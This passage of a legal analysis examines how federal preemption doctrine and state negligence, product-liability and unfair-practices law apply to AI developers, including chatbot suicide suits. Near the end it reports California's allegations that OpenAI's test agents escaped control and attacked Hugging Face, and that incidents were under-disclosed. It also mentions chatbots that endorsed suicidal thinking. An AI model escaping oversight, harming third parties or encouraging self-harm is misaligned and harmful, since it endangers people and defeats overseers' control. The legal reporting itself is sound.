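Even when "requirement" covers tort law, many preemption clauses bar only state requirements that differ from federal ones or add to them. They do not bar a parallel duty, which is a state-law duty that requires nothing beyond what federal law requires. *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) arose after Lora Lohr's pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery. Her case involved the same preemption clause that later defeated Riegel's, but her pacemaker had reached the market by a quicker route, in which the FDA checked mainly that it was substantially equivalent to an older device.

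The Court let Lohr's claims go ahead. The FDA had never required her pacemaker to have a particular design, so a jury verdict would not contradict any specific federal rule. The justices also held that Florida could award damages for breach of a state duty that matched a federal one. Such damages give the injured person a remedy for conduct that federal law already forbids, without changing the rules the company must follow.

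*Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005) applied the idea to pesticides. Texas peanut farmers said that a Dow weedkiller had damaged their crops, although its label recommended it wherever peanuts grow. The federal pesticide statute forbids state requirements "for labeling or packaging" that differ from federal ones. The Court held that the statute did not bar claims for defective design, defective manufacture, negligent testing and breach of express warranty, because none of them imposed a labeling or packaging requirement. The farmers' fraud and failure-to-warn claims concerned the label, but they could also proceed if the state duty matched the federal ban on misleading labels.

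A lower court had reasoned that a verdict on the design would push Dow to change its label, and was therefore a labelling requirement. The Supreme Court disagreed, because a requirement is a rule that a company must obey, not a verdict that merely gives it a reason to act. Judges should therefore look at the legal duty behind the claim rather than guess how the company will react to losing. This helps anyone suing an AI developer, since almost any large verdict might lead a company to publish more, test more or hire outside auditors.

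### What the Roundup decision changed

On June 25, 2026, the Supreme Court made it harder to show that duties are parallel. John Durnell had used Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years when he developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no cancer warning. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved that label and has consistently concluded that glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, is not likely to cause cancer in humans. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classified glyphosate as a probable human carcinogen in 2015.

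*Monsanto v. Durnell* depended on the same clause as *Bates*. The Missouri courts had thought the duties parallel, since state law and the federal statute both call for adequate warnings. Seven justices disagreed and, according to the law firm Dechert's summary of the opinion, thought this comparison was made at "far too high a level of generality". The manufacturer must use the EPA-approved label and may not change it without permission, so the approved label is itself the federal requirement, and a state-law duty to add a cancer warning is an additional requirement.

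Durnell also relied on a provision that registering a pesticide is no defence to an offence under the statute. The majority held that the provision concerns only the EPA's own enforcement. He also argued that the EPA might react slowly to new evidence. The majority replied that manufacturers must report such evidence and that anyone can petition for a review.

Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, thought the real federal requirement was the statute's continuing ban on inadequate labels. An agency's approval is only a judgment that a label meets that standard, and the judgment may be wrong or go out of date. She also pointed out that the Court in *Bates* had sent the farmers' case back for a comparison of the state and federal duties, which would have been unnecessary if approval of the label had settled the matter.

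Monsanto had already settled more than 100,000 Roundup claims for about $11 billion, and about 65,000 suits were pending in state courts, according to the law professor Michael Herz in The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026). Herz stresses that the ruling does not bar claims other than failure to warn, and he warns against drawing larger lessons from a dispute about one provision of one statute. Hjelmaas, in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, expects the ruling to extend to other statutes that combine an approval process with a similar clause.

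Hjelmaas is probably right about those statutes, since the majority cited similar clauses for non-prescription drugs, cosmetics, food, meat and poultry. But all of those clauses concern labelling. The effect on AI depends on whether a federal agency makes specific safety decisions. Suppose Congress barred state requirements that differ from federal ones and told an agency to approve each model's safety report before release. A claim that the report should have mentioned another danger would then closely resemble Durnell's. The FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers instead of government approval of each model, so developers would have fewer federal decisions to cite against such a claim.

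### Savings clauses and federal purposes

The federal vehicle safety statute has contained a compliance savings clause since 1966. Under the clause's current wording in the U.S. Code, compliance with a federal standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law".

Alexis Geier was driving a 1987 Honda Accord without an airbag when she hit a tree. She sued Honda for not installing one. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the justices agreed that the savings clause took her suit outside the statute's express preemption clause. But five of them held that ordinary conflict preemption still applied. The Department of Transportation had deliberately let carmakers choose among airbags, automatic seat belts and other devices, and had phased the devices in. It wanted to learn which worked best, bring down costs and win over a public that disliked automatic belts. A state duty to put airbags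 in every car would have defeated that plan.

For some years companies could cite *Geier* whenever a federal rule gave them a choice. *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) limited that argument. Thanh Williamson died in a collision while wearing a lap belt in a Mazda minivan. Federal rules allowed either a lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt in her seat, so Mazda argued that a state jury could not require the lap-and-shoulder belt.

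All eight justices who took part rejected the defence. The department had left the choice open mainly because it doubted that shoulder belts in those seats were worth their cost, and it was not trying to preserve a variety of belts. The Court reasoned that if a judgment about cost were enough to block state lawsuits, nearly every federal safety standard would become a maximum as well as a minimum, and the savings clause would protect very little. Duke University's *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act* (2021) reports that the federal appeals courts generally agree that *Williamson* supplies the test for implied preemption under this statute.

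A federal AI statute would probably leave developers many choices about how to test their models and reduce risks. Under *Williamson*, that freedom alone should not bar a claim that a developer chose badly. Under *Geier*, it might, if the responsible agency explained that it wanted companies to try different methods so that it could compare them. An AI agency might well want this, because nobody yet knows which safety methods work best.

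In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court allowed a state damages suit where Congress had written no preemption clause. Diana Levine, a musician, lost her forearm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug reached an artery. She argued that the label should have warned more strongly against injecting the drug that way, and Wyeth replied that the FDA had approved the label. Six justices ruled for Levine. FDA rules let the company strengthen a warning without waiting for permission, and Wyeth had no clear evidence that the agency would have rejected a stronger warning. Congress had also known about state drug suits for decades without stopping them.

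The FDA had declared in the introduction to a 2006 regulation that such suits conflicted with its work. The majority gave this no weight because the agency had reversed its earlier position without letting the states comment. The Federal Trade Commission has at least invited comments on its policy statement about state AI laws, but a court would still examine the agency's explanation of how a state law causes a conflict, not simply accept its conclusion that one exists.

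### When federal law occupies the field

*Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984) is the most surprising case on the states' side, because the Supreme Court had held only a year earlier that the federal government occupies the field of nuclear safety, which left states without the power to regulate it. Karen Silkwood worked at a plutonium plant in Oklahoma and was contaminated there shortly before she died in a car crash. Her father won a jury award of $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. Kerr-McGee argued that punishing a nuclear company for unsafe operation regulates nuclear safety.

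Five justices held that federal law did not bar the punitive award. They relied on the history of the nuclear statutes. In 1957 Congress had passed a law to limit and help cover what the nuclear industry might owe after an accident, which made sense only if injured people could sue under state law. Congress had also given injured people no federal claim, and the majority found it hard to believe that it would leave them without a remedy and not say so. The majority admitted some tension in letting a jury punish a company for conduct that a state agency could not forbid, but thought Congress had accepted it.

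The FRONTIER Act likewise gives an injured person no federal claim against a developer. But *Silkwood* depended on evidence of what Congress had assumed about lawsuits, and the plaintiffs lost a later case that lacked such evidence. In *Kurns v. Railroad Friction Products* (2012), the family of a locomotive repairman sued over asbestos in brake parts. The Court held that federal law occupied the field of locomotive equipment and barred the suit, reasoning that a state can regulate as effectively by awarding damages as by issuing orders.

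A claimant under a new AI statute would be much safer if something on the record, such as a committee report or a sponsor's speech, showed that Congress expected damages suits to continue, because courts might read silence either way.

### Relabelled rules

Bullock interprets the June draft using *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), which concerned a California law on pigs that cannot walk. The law required slaughterhouses to kill such pigs at once and keep their meat out of the food supply, while federal rules let an inspector examine them and sometimes approve the meat. The law also banned the sale of the meat, and California argued that this ban regulated sales, not slaughterhouse operations.

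The Court unanimously rejected the distinction, because a slaughterhouse could comply with the sales ban only by handling the pigs as California wanted. If the distinction held, a state could get around the preemption clause by attaching any forbidden rule to the sale of the product. The Court accepted that a state might ban the slaughter of horses entirely, because such a ban keeps the animals out of the slaughterhouse and doesn't govern what happens inside it.

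An AI developer might try to extend this reasoning from statutes to tort law by arguing that a verdict for failing to test amounts to an order to test.

The argument has some force, but *Bates* limits it. Courts compare the legal duty with the preemption clause, and the duty in negligence is to take reasonable care. That duty applies to people and businesses generally, unlike California's sales ban, which covered only slaughterhouse meat. The developer would have a stronger argument if a state's courts gradually turned reasonable care into fixed rules for AI, for example by holding that every developer must run a particular test before release.

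In *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II*, decided unanimously in May 2026, the Court treated tort law as regulation, which helped the injured person. As Davis and Wilde explain, federal law bars states from enforcing laws related to the prices, routes and services of trucking companies, but preserves the states' "safety regulatory authority" over motor vehicles. A man injured by a truck had sued the broker that chose the trucking company. The Court assumed that the ban covered his claim and held that the safety exception saved it. According to Jones Skelton & Hochuli's *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC*, the Court described common-law duties as a traditional way for states to regulate safety.

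That reasoning could hurt claimants if a statute bans states from "regulating" AI. If negligence law is part of a state's authority to regulate trucks, the ban may cover negligence law too. But the decision isn't strong precedent on this point, because nobody argued the other side. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* notes that all the parties agreed that common-law duties are part of a state's authority to regulate trucks.

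### Did the moratorium bar product liability suits?

The 2025 moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, a paper opposing the moratorium, argued that it would block suits over wrongful deaths, misdiagnoses and fraud. The paper said that the Supreme Court "has made it clear" that "regulating" includes common law and product liability claims under generally applicable laws.

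The Court has not made that clear. In *Cipollone* it thought that "regulations" most naturally meant enactments, and in *Sprietsma* it held that "a law or regulation" did not include the common law. *Kurns* supports the paper, but it concerned a field that Congress had taken over, and the moratorium contained no federal rules that could fill a field.

The paper has a better argument in the moratorium's own exceptions. One of them would have saved a law that did not impose a "design, performance, data-handling, documentation, civil liability" or other requirement on AI. It would also have saved a law that did, if the requirement came from a generally applicable law and applied in the same manner to non-AI systems with "comparable functions". Civil liability would need no exception unless the ban might otherwise reach it, so a court could easily conclude that Congress had counted liability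 among the requirements it was suspending. *Sprietsma* would then help little, because the boating statute had a clause that protected common-law suits and the moratorium had none.

The paper seems to go too far when it argues that the exception would have saved nothing because AI usually replaces a person and not a comparable machine. If a hospital's AI system fails to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, it can be compared with an older alarm that follows fixed rules. The alarm does much the same job, and negligence law applies to both in the same way. A comparable product is much harder to find for a chatbot that discusses suicide with a 14-year-old, as in the Florida case the paper describes. The moratorium also defined AI so broadly that a developer might have argued that the old alarm counted as AI too, which would have left the court with nothing to compare the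 new system to.

The drafting created another problem, because the text that the paper reproduces joins the exceptions with "and". On a literal reading, a law would have had to meet all of them, including having the removal of legal obstacles to AI as its primary purpose. Negligence law doesn't have that purpose. A developer's lawyers would certainly have argued for the literal reading, though a judge might well have rejected it because hardly any law would have met every exception.

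So the paper was right that the moratorium put product liability suits in serious danger, but wrong to present it as settled law that they would be lost. Many of these suits would probably have survived in courts that followed *Sprietsma*, after years of appeals.

### How would the 2026 wordings fare?

The June 2026 draft was safer for claimants. It covered only a "law or regulation specifically regulating" the development of AI models. The phrase "law or regulation" resembles the wording in *Sprietsma*, and "specifically" is hard to apply to a duty that binds everyone. The draft also preserved generally applicable laws.

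A developer could still have replied that the particular claim was about model development. The draft defined development to include evaluating a model before deployment and deciding whether it was safe enough to deploy, which is what a jury would judge in a suit over careless release. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Altria Group, Inc. v. Good* (2008) suggests an answer. Smokers of "light" cigarettes had sued under Maine's law against deceptive practices, and the tobacco company relied on the same clause as in *Cipollone*. The Court held that the words "based on smoking and health" described the state rule, not its application in a particular case, so the clause did not cover a general duty not to deceive, even when the deception was about cigarettes. By the same logic, negligence law does not specifically regulate AI merely because the defendant is an AI company.

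The FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects, but its wording is more dangerous for lawsuits because its list of forbidden state measures ends with "other requirement". After *Riegel* and *Durnell*, a developer would have a good argument that these words include common-law duties. The claimant could answer that the bill preserves generally applicable laws, and that "other requirement" follows a list of government commands and should mean something similar. Both answers are reasonable, but neither is as strong as an explicit savings clause for damages suits.

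If the clause does cover common-law duties, the result would depend on the type of claim:

- **Careless testing.** This claim touches none of the bill's three subjects directly, and *Cipollone* and *Bates* help it further, because both separated testing from what a company has to tell people.
- **Failure to warn.** This remains the most exposed claim, since the suits that failed in *Cipollone* and *Durnell* also rested on a duty to warn.
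- **Broken promises.** A customer who relied on a developer's express promise about safety could cite *Cipollone*, since the company and not the state wrote the promise. A stranger hurt by the model would usually have no such claim, because warranties mostly protect buyers.
- **Breach of the federal rules.** A state duty that matches a federal one is arguably not "new", so *Lohr* and *Bates* help. But the claimant needs a duty that state law already recognised.

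That last condition comes from *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001). Patients said that a consultant had lied to the FDA to get bone screws onto the market. The Court barred the claims, holding that punishing fraud on a federal agency is up to that agency. So someone injured by an AI model could not win just by showing that the developer had lied in a report to the Commerce Department. She might still use the report as evidence that the developer knew about the danger and released the model anyway.

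### Congress can close the route

Congress can amend a statute to remove whatever courts have preserved by interpreting it. The U.S. Congress' *Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 10050, would do so for vehicles by abolishing common-law liability for failing to build or equip a vehicle beyond the applicable federal safety standards. Representative Mike Flood introduced it on August 6, 2026, with three other Republicans, including Jay Obernolte, the lead sponsor of the FRONTIER Act.

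An amendment from May would change only a few words of the vehicle savings clause to protect manufacturers that comply with a standard from suits that the clause now preserves. The House Transportation Committee's *Amendment Offered by Mr. Mast of Florida* (2026) would change "does not exempt" to "exempts" and add "for failure to exceed such standard" at the end. PolicyRisk's *Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act of 2026* describes the Senate version of Flood's bill as adding the same phrase to the same clause.

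The Williamson family would lose under such a law, because the federal standard allowed the lap belt. A family could still sue if a belt was badly made and broke, because that claim does not depend on a stricter standard than the federal one. Claims about features that no federal standard covers might also survive, although manufacturers would dispute which features are covered.

The bill's supporters worry about cases like the one against Wabash National, a trailer maker. Lockridge (2024), in *Wabash Underride Verdict Raises Questions About Regulations*, reported a $462 million verdict over a rear guard, the bar meant to stop a car from sliding under a trailer, even though the trailer had met federal standards when Wabash built it. A judge later cut the award to about $120 million.

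*Congressman Flood Leads Bicameral Bill Cracking Down on Excessive Trucking Lawsuits* (2026), from Congressman Mike Flood's office, presents the bill as a remedy for a patchwork of state standards that raises costs. The American Trucking Associations' *ATA Backs Bill to Preserve Universal Vehicle Safety Regs* (2026) adds that federal regulators weigh engineering evidence and costs, and blames the suits on "an ambiguity in current law". The comparison between regulators and juries is fair, and close to Justice Scalia's in *Riegel*. But the claim of ambiguity is not fair, because the present clause plainly provides that compliance does not exempt a manufacturer from liability, and the Court in *Williamson* gave it roughly its ordinary meaning. The bill would reverse a choice Congress made in 1966.

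The bill, like the FRONTIER Act, is before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It does not apply to AI developers, but a similar sentence in an AI statute would probably limit injured people's claims more than it would in vehicle law. Federal vehicle standards set measurable levels of performance, such as how much force a trailer guard must withstand. The FRONTIER Act would mostly hold large developers, apart from the very largest, to safety frameworks that they write themselves. A developer could then comply fully by promising little and keeping that promise, and an injured person could not argue in court that it should have done more.

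## What can state laws that never mention AI require of developers?

State laws on negligence, defective products and deceptive business practices already apply to AI developers, although most never mention AI. Preemption proposals usually exempt such laws as "generally applicable". Their requirements are hard to list in advance because judges and juries work them out case by case, after someone has been injured. So far they have done so mainly for chatbots, often in suits over users who died by suicide.

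### How a jury decides which safeguards were reasonable

To show that a developer failed to take reasonable care, the claimant usually points to a precaution the developer didn't take and argues that a reasonable company would have. According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), courts then consider the foreseeable risks, the seriousness of the possible harm and the burden of adequate safeguards.

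Judge Learned Hand turned these factors into a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Under the Hand formula, leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution would reduce the risk without removing it, the right-hand side is the expected harm that it would prevent.

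Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users and contributes to the deaths of two of them in an average year. The company could build a system that recognises when a user is planning suicide, ends the conversation and offers a crisis line. This would cost $4 million a year, including subscriptions lost to false alarms, and would prevent three-quarters of the deaths. If a court values each death at $10 million, the system would prevent $15 million of expected harm a year, so the company was negligent not to build it. The claimant might argue that staff should also have read every flagged conversation, which would cost another $20 million a year and prevent half of the remaining deaths. Reasonable care would not require this, because it would prevent only $2.5 million of expected harm a year.

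Juries rarely do this arithmetic, and nobody knows the probabilities for a new model very precisely. But because of the formula, a claimant's lawyers look in disclosure for evidence such as an internal estimate of the risk or an email about what a safeguard would have cost.

The best-known pending case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. In their *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), his parents brought seven claims against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, including negligence and strict product liability. They allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them (Fortune, 2025). They also allege that OpenAI used a safeguard to protect copyright but not to prevent self-harm, according to *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (Watwe,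 2025). If a jury believed the second allegation, B (the burden of taking the precaution) would be little more than the cost of extending an existing tool.

OpenAI mainly disputes causation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company argues the chatbot directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. A claimant has to prove every element of negligence, so a developer whose safeguards are found inadequate can still win if the claimant fails to prove causation.

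Courts also shape the standard when they rule for developers. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT produced a false summary accusing him of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, she found that no reasonable person would have taken the output as fact given ChatGPT's warnings, and that OpenAI's extensive work on reducing errors showed it had not been negligent. AEI, a free-market think tank, published a commentary welcoming the ruling because it gives companies a reason to warn users and keep reducing errors.

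The incentive is rather weak. The Hand formula would test whether a company took a particular cheap precaution, and large spending on accuracy in general doesn't show that it did. A warning that protects a journalist checking a story may also do little for a distressed teenager.

AI Frontiers also raises the concern that judges lack technical expertise, and adds that it may be premature to rely heavily on tort law while norms around AI are still forming. These concerns are fair when the question is how to train a frontier model, but less convincing when it is whether a company should end a conversation in which a child is planning suicide, because a jury can judge that without knowing much about machine learning.

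### Is a chatbot a product?

Software copies are normally identical, so a claimant in a strict product liability case will seldom argue that her copy was made incorrectly. She will usually argue that the design is defective or that the company failed to warn of a danger.

Design cases involve much of the same weighing as the Hand formula. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. In a 1978 case about a construction loader, the state's Supreme Court held that once a claimant shows that the design caused her injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. This rule helps claimants a great deal when the company holds most of the evidence, and California did not need an AI law to adopt it.

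But the claimant can use these rules only if what hurt her was a product. Megan Garcia's case produced the first important ruling on chatbots. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024, after forming an intense attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. She sued Google and the app's maker, Character Technologies. The company argued that software is not a tangible good and so falls outside strict liability, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* recounts. On May 21, 2025, a federal judge in Florida rejected the argument and let most of the case continue.

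According to Mondaq, the judge treated the app as a product only for defects in its design, not for ideas or expressions within it. A missing age check would therefore count, but a character's expression of a harmful idea would not. The judge refused to allow an early appeal, and the parties have since agreed to settle, as *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI* notes. The ruling is therefore one trial judge's view of Florida law, and other courts may disagree.

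A San Francisco court may be the next to decide what these laws require of developers. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the city's Superior Court coordinated twelve suits in which users or their families allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thinking or gave information about self-harm. Coordination puts similar cases before one judge, who can decide shared legal questions once. The defence firm Arnold & Porter stresses that coordination does not address the merits. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its filings as a "software based service".

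If the court accepted that description, the claimants would lose strict liability and its favourable burden of proof. They would keep their claims in ordinary negligence, which covers services as well as products. So the dispute over the label matters, though perhaps less than the attention it gets suggests.

### Users, victims and the duty of care

The Florida judge let Garcia's negligence claim go ahead, which implies that a chatbot company can owe a duty to its users. Developers in other cases still dispute that they owe such a duty, at least to people who use a general-purpose chatbot as a therapist.

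A developer's duty to a stranger whom a user hurts is harder to establish. American courts generally do not hold one person responsible for controlling another, or for warning about that person's crimes, unless the two have a special relationship. California's best-known exception, from 1976, covers therapists whose patients threaten an identifiable victim.

A woman whose husband died in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In Connecticut, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A suit in California state court concerns her death, and another in federal court concerns his. OpenAI asked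 the federal judge to pause the case over his death because of the state suit, but the judge refused in April 2026, as the Daily Journal (2026) reported. The decision was procedural, but it means two court systems may rule separately on much the same ChatGPT conversations.

The Florida widow's chances may depend on how she describes OpenAI's mistake. If she says it failed to alert the police, she needs something like the therapist exception, and OpenAI will argue that it has no such relationship with any of its hundreds of millions of users. If she says it designed a model that readily helps plan a shooting, her claim concerns the company's own conduct. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap*, an essay on the White House framework of March 2026, points out that state law has long held manufacturers responsible for defects that make foreseeable misuse more likely.

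These cases also matter for catastrophic risk. If someone built a biological weapon with a model's help, anyone it killed would almost certainly be a stranger to the developer. If courts find no duty to strangers, negligence law will give developers little reason to prevent the misuse that frontier safety laws mainly target.

### Speech law and Section 230

Developers have two further defences that most manufacturers lack. The first is the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to punish speech, including through damages suits, and may protect a chatbot's output because it consists of words. The judge in Garcia's case was not prepared to treat that output as protected speech so early in the case, but she did not rule the defence out.

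*How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026), written for FIRE, a free speech organisation, begins with a case in which two people picked mushrooms using an encyclopedia, ate some that it described as safe, and needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher and lost. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that a publisher has no duty to check them. A developer whose model gives dangerously wrong advice will cite this case. But the same court contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools. It added that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also be a product.

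Recent social media trials suggest a way around the problem. Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* reports that in March 2026 a California jury held Meta and YouTube liable for a young woman's addiction after her lawyers challenged features of the apps rather than the posts on them. According to the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner, the court distinguished liability for content from liability for design when it rejected Meta's speech defence.

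Design is harder to separate from content in chatbots. An endless feed exists apart from the posts in it, but a language model's design appears mainly in the sentences it produces. Claims about age checks, usage limits or the lack of a cut-off for dangerous conversations fit the distinction fairly well. A claim that a company trained its model to be too agreeable fits less well, because users encounter that defect only through the model's words.

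The other defence is Section 230, a 1996 federal statute that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". It also preempts inconsistent state law, and expressly bars liability as well as regulation. If someone posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the poster but usually not Meta. Reason argues that a chatbot writes its own answers, so the company behind it has no other provider to blame. This seems right for most answers, although a developer has a better case when its model merely repeats a passage from someone's website.

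The ruling in Garcia's case did not address Section 230. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* suggests that treating chatbots as products could weaken that defence in later cases. The more developers insist that a chatbot's words are their own protected speech, the harder it becomes for them to attribute those words to somebody else.

Speech law may also limit what courts can order. In April 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to cut off one man's access to ChatGPT, at the request of a plaintiff suing as Doe. According to Gadget Review's *A Judge Cut One Man Off From ChatGPT*, OpenAI cited the Supreme Court's precedent on access to social media, but the court did not discuss the man's own speech rights. An appeals court would probably address those rights.

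### Unfair business practices and public nuisance

A state attorney general can enforce the state's law against unfair or deceptive business practices without waiting for an injured person to sue. On October 14, 2026, eight attorneys general, including Arizona's and West Virginia's, filed separate suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the suits and many claims similar to earlier ones against Meta. Oregon has since sued for $2 billion over age checks and parental controls that it considers inadequate (EconoTimes, *Oregon Attorney General Files $2 Billion ChatGPT Safety Lawsuit*, 2026).

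Most of these suits concern children or people in distress. California's suit of November 16, 2026, filed after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, goes further and challenges how OpenAI develops and tests its models. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models, tested them in an environment with known flaws, and missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public it ran such tests in secure environments with robust monitoring, and that the company broke its own internal policies.

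Bonta relies on two old, general laws. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares, such as blocking a road or polluting the air.

The fraud theory depends on what OpenAI told people. Like the claims about "light" cigarettes in *Altria*, it rests on a duty not to deceive that applies to every business. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 losses of control but had publicly disclosed only 27. Under this theory alone, a developer could protect itself by promising less. The nuisance claim does not depend on any promise, but it is less certain. California courts have upheld a nuisance claim against companies that promoted lead paint, while Oklahoma's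 Supreme Court rejected one against an opioid maker because the claim extended nuisance law too far.

California is seeking the profits from the alleged violations and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. The two OpenAI defendants would together owe $400,000 if each of 80 incidents counted as a violation, but $5 billion if each of a million misled users did.

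The court orders that California seeks may matter more than the money. A judge who ordered OpenAI to isolate its test systems from the internet would in effect impose a safety rule on one company, under a law that never mentions AI. The FRONTIER Act might not prevent this, because isolating test systems falls outside its three subjects of transparency, auditing and incident reporting. But the Act lists an "order" among the state measures it forbids, so OpenAI could challenge any injunction that required it to report future incidents to the state.

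Four days earlier, four nonprofits had sought much more under the same Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies as defendants. The nonprofits want a judge to stop the defendants from developing or deploying new models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The practices they call unlawful include developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the complaint, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

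Much of their evidence comes from the companies. They cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said there is a 25% chance of AI going "really, really badly", and Anthropic's share prospectus, which warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. Such statements make it hard for the companies to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger, but they do not establish that building the models is already unlawful or unfair.

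The nonprofits also face obstacles that Bonta does not. Private plaintiffs cannot collect civil penalties, and they must have lost money or property because of the practice, although California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to respond to the practice. California judges may also decline to issue orders under this law when a case would require them to settle complex economic policy. Whether to halt frontier AI development seems a clear example, so a court is much more likely to order OpenAI to secure its tests than to order five companies to stop development.

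The law's ban on "unlawful" practices also lets plaintiffs sue over violations of other statutes. According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), the family of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died by suicide, argues that ChatGPT in effect practised therapy without a licence. Pennsylvania has made a similar claim about medicine against Character Technologies. A state could use existing licensing laws to keep a chatbot from posing as a doctor without passing any rule about AI, but these laws would be of little use against a model that helps with cyberattacks.

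### What does "generally applicable" mean?

All these suits would be safest from preemption if courts agreed that the laws behind them were generally applicable. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, found no cases that did much to clarify what the phrase would mean in an AI statute. He thinks California's frontier AI law would probably not qualify, because its requirements apply specifically to AI companies.

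Bullock is less sure about some laws that do not name AI. Tennessee's ELVIS Act bans copying a musician's voice without permission by any technological means. Its text does not single out AI, but the legislature passed it in 2024 because AI had made such copying much easier. Other laws predate modern AI but happen to burden it more than other technologies. He expects long litigation over such cases, with courts reaching different answers.

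Just Security adds that the phrase has no history in preemption statutes and may come from religious freedom cases, where courts consider whether a law singles out religious conduct. Its example is a state law that requires employers to audit automated hiring tools for bias. The underlying ban on discrimination applies to everyone, but the duty to audit applies only to automated tools, so a court could call the law general or specific depending on which it looked at.

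The essay's main complaint is that the industry responds to AI bills by arguing that existing law already provides enough protection, but when an injured person sues under that law, developers argue that a chatbot is not a product and that they owed the user no duty. If Congress preempted AI statutes and kept only general ones, the injured person could end up with no protection under either.

Some of this criticism is unfair. A company can consistently believe that negligence law covers chatbots and that it was not negligent, and OpenAI's causation argument in the Raine case is an example. Trade groups and defence lawyers also speak for different clients. But the criticism is justified when a developer argues that a whole branch of law does not apply to its technology. Legislators who are told that product liability makes an AI bill unnecessary should find out whether the companies accept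 that their models are products.

Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, defends general law on principle. A job applicant rejected because of his race suffers the same harm whether the cause was a biased manager, a faulty spreadsheet or an algorithm, so Lyons sees no reason for heavier penalties when AI is involved. He argues that AI-specific rules discourage companies from adopting systems that might be less biased than people, and impose compliance costs that large firms can afford but start-ups often cannot. If AI reveals a gap in the law, he would fix the law for everyone.

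The fairness argument is strong where AI does a job that people or older tools also did, as in hiring, but weaker for dangers with no close human equivalent, such as hundreds of AI agents escaping from a test. Lyons also wants courts to apply existing principles consistently, which should make the law more predictable. For now, a developer still cannot know whether most state courts will treat its chatbot as a product.

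The phrase could be awkward in a statute, as one of his own examples shows. He praises Utah's AI law for striking the right balance because it provides that using AI is no defence to a consumer protection claim. But the law also requires businesses to disclose when customers are dealing with generative AI. It names the technology and puts a special duty on those who use it, so a court could easily decide that it is not generally applicable. It would then need another exception, such as the FRONTIER Act's saving for rules on deployers.

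States would face the same difficulty if their courts ruled for the developers. If a state supreme court held that a chatbot is a service and not a product, the legislature could reverse that ruling with one sentence. But a sentence that named chatbots would single out AI and might lose the protection that product liability law had before. The legislature could instead write the rule for all software, much as Tennessee wrote its law for all technology, but a developer would then argue that chatbots were the real target.

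## Can a state write new liability, evidence and procedure rules for AI?

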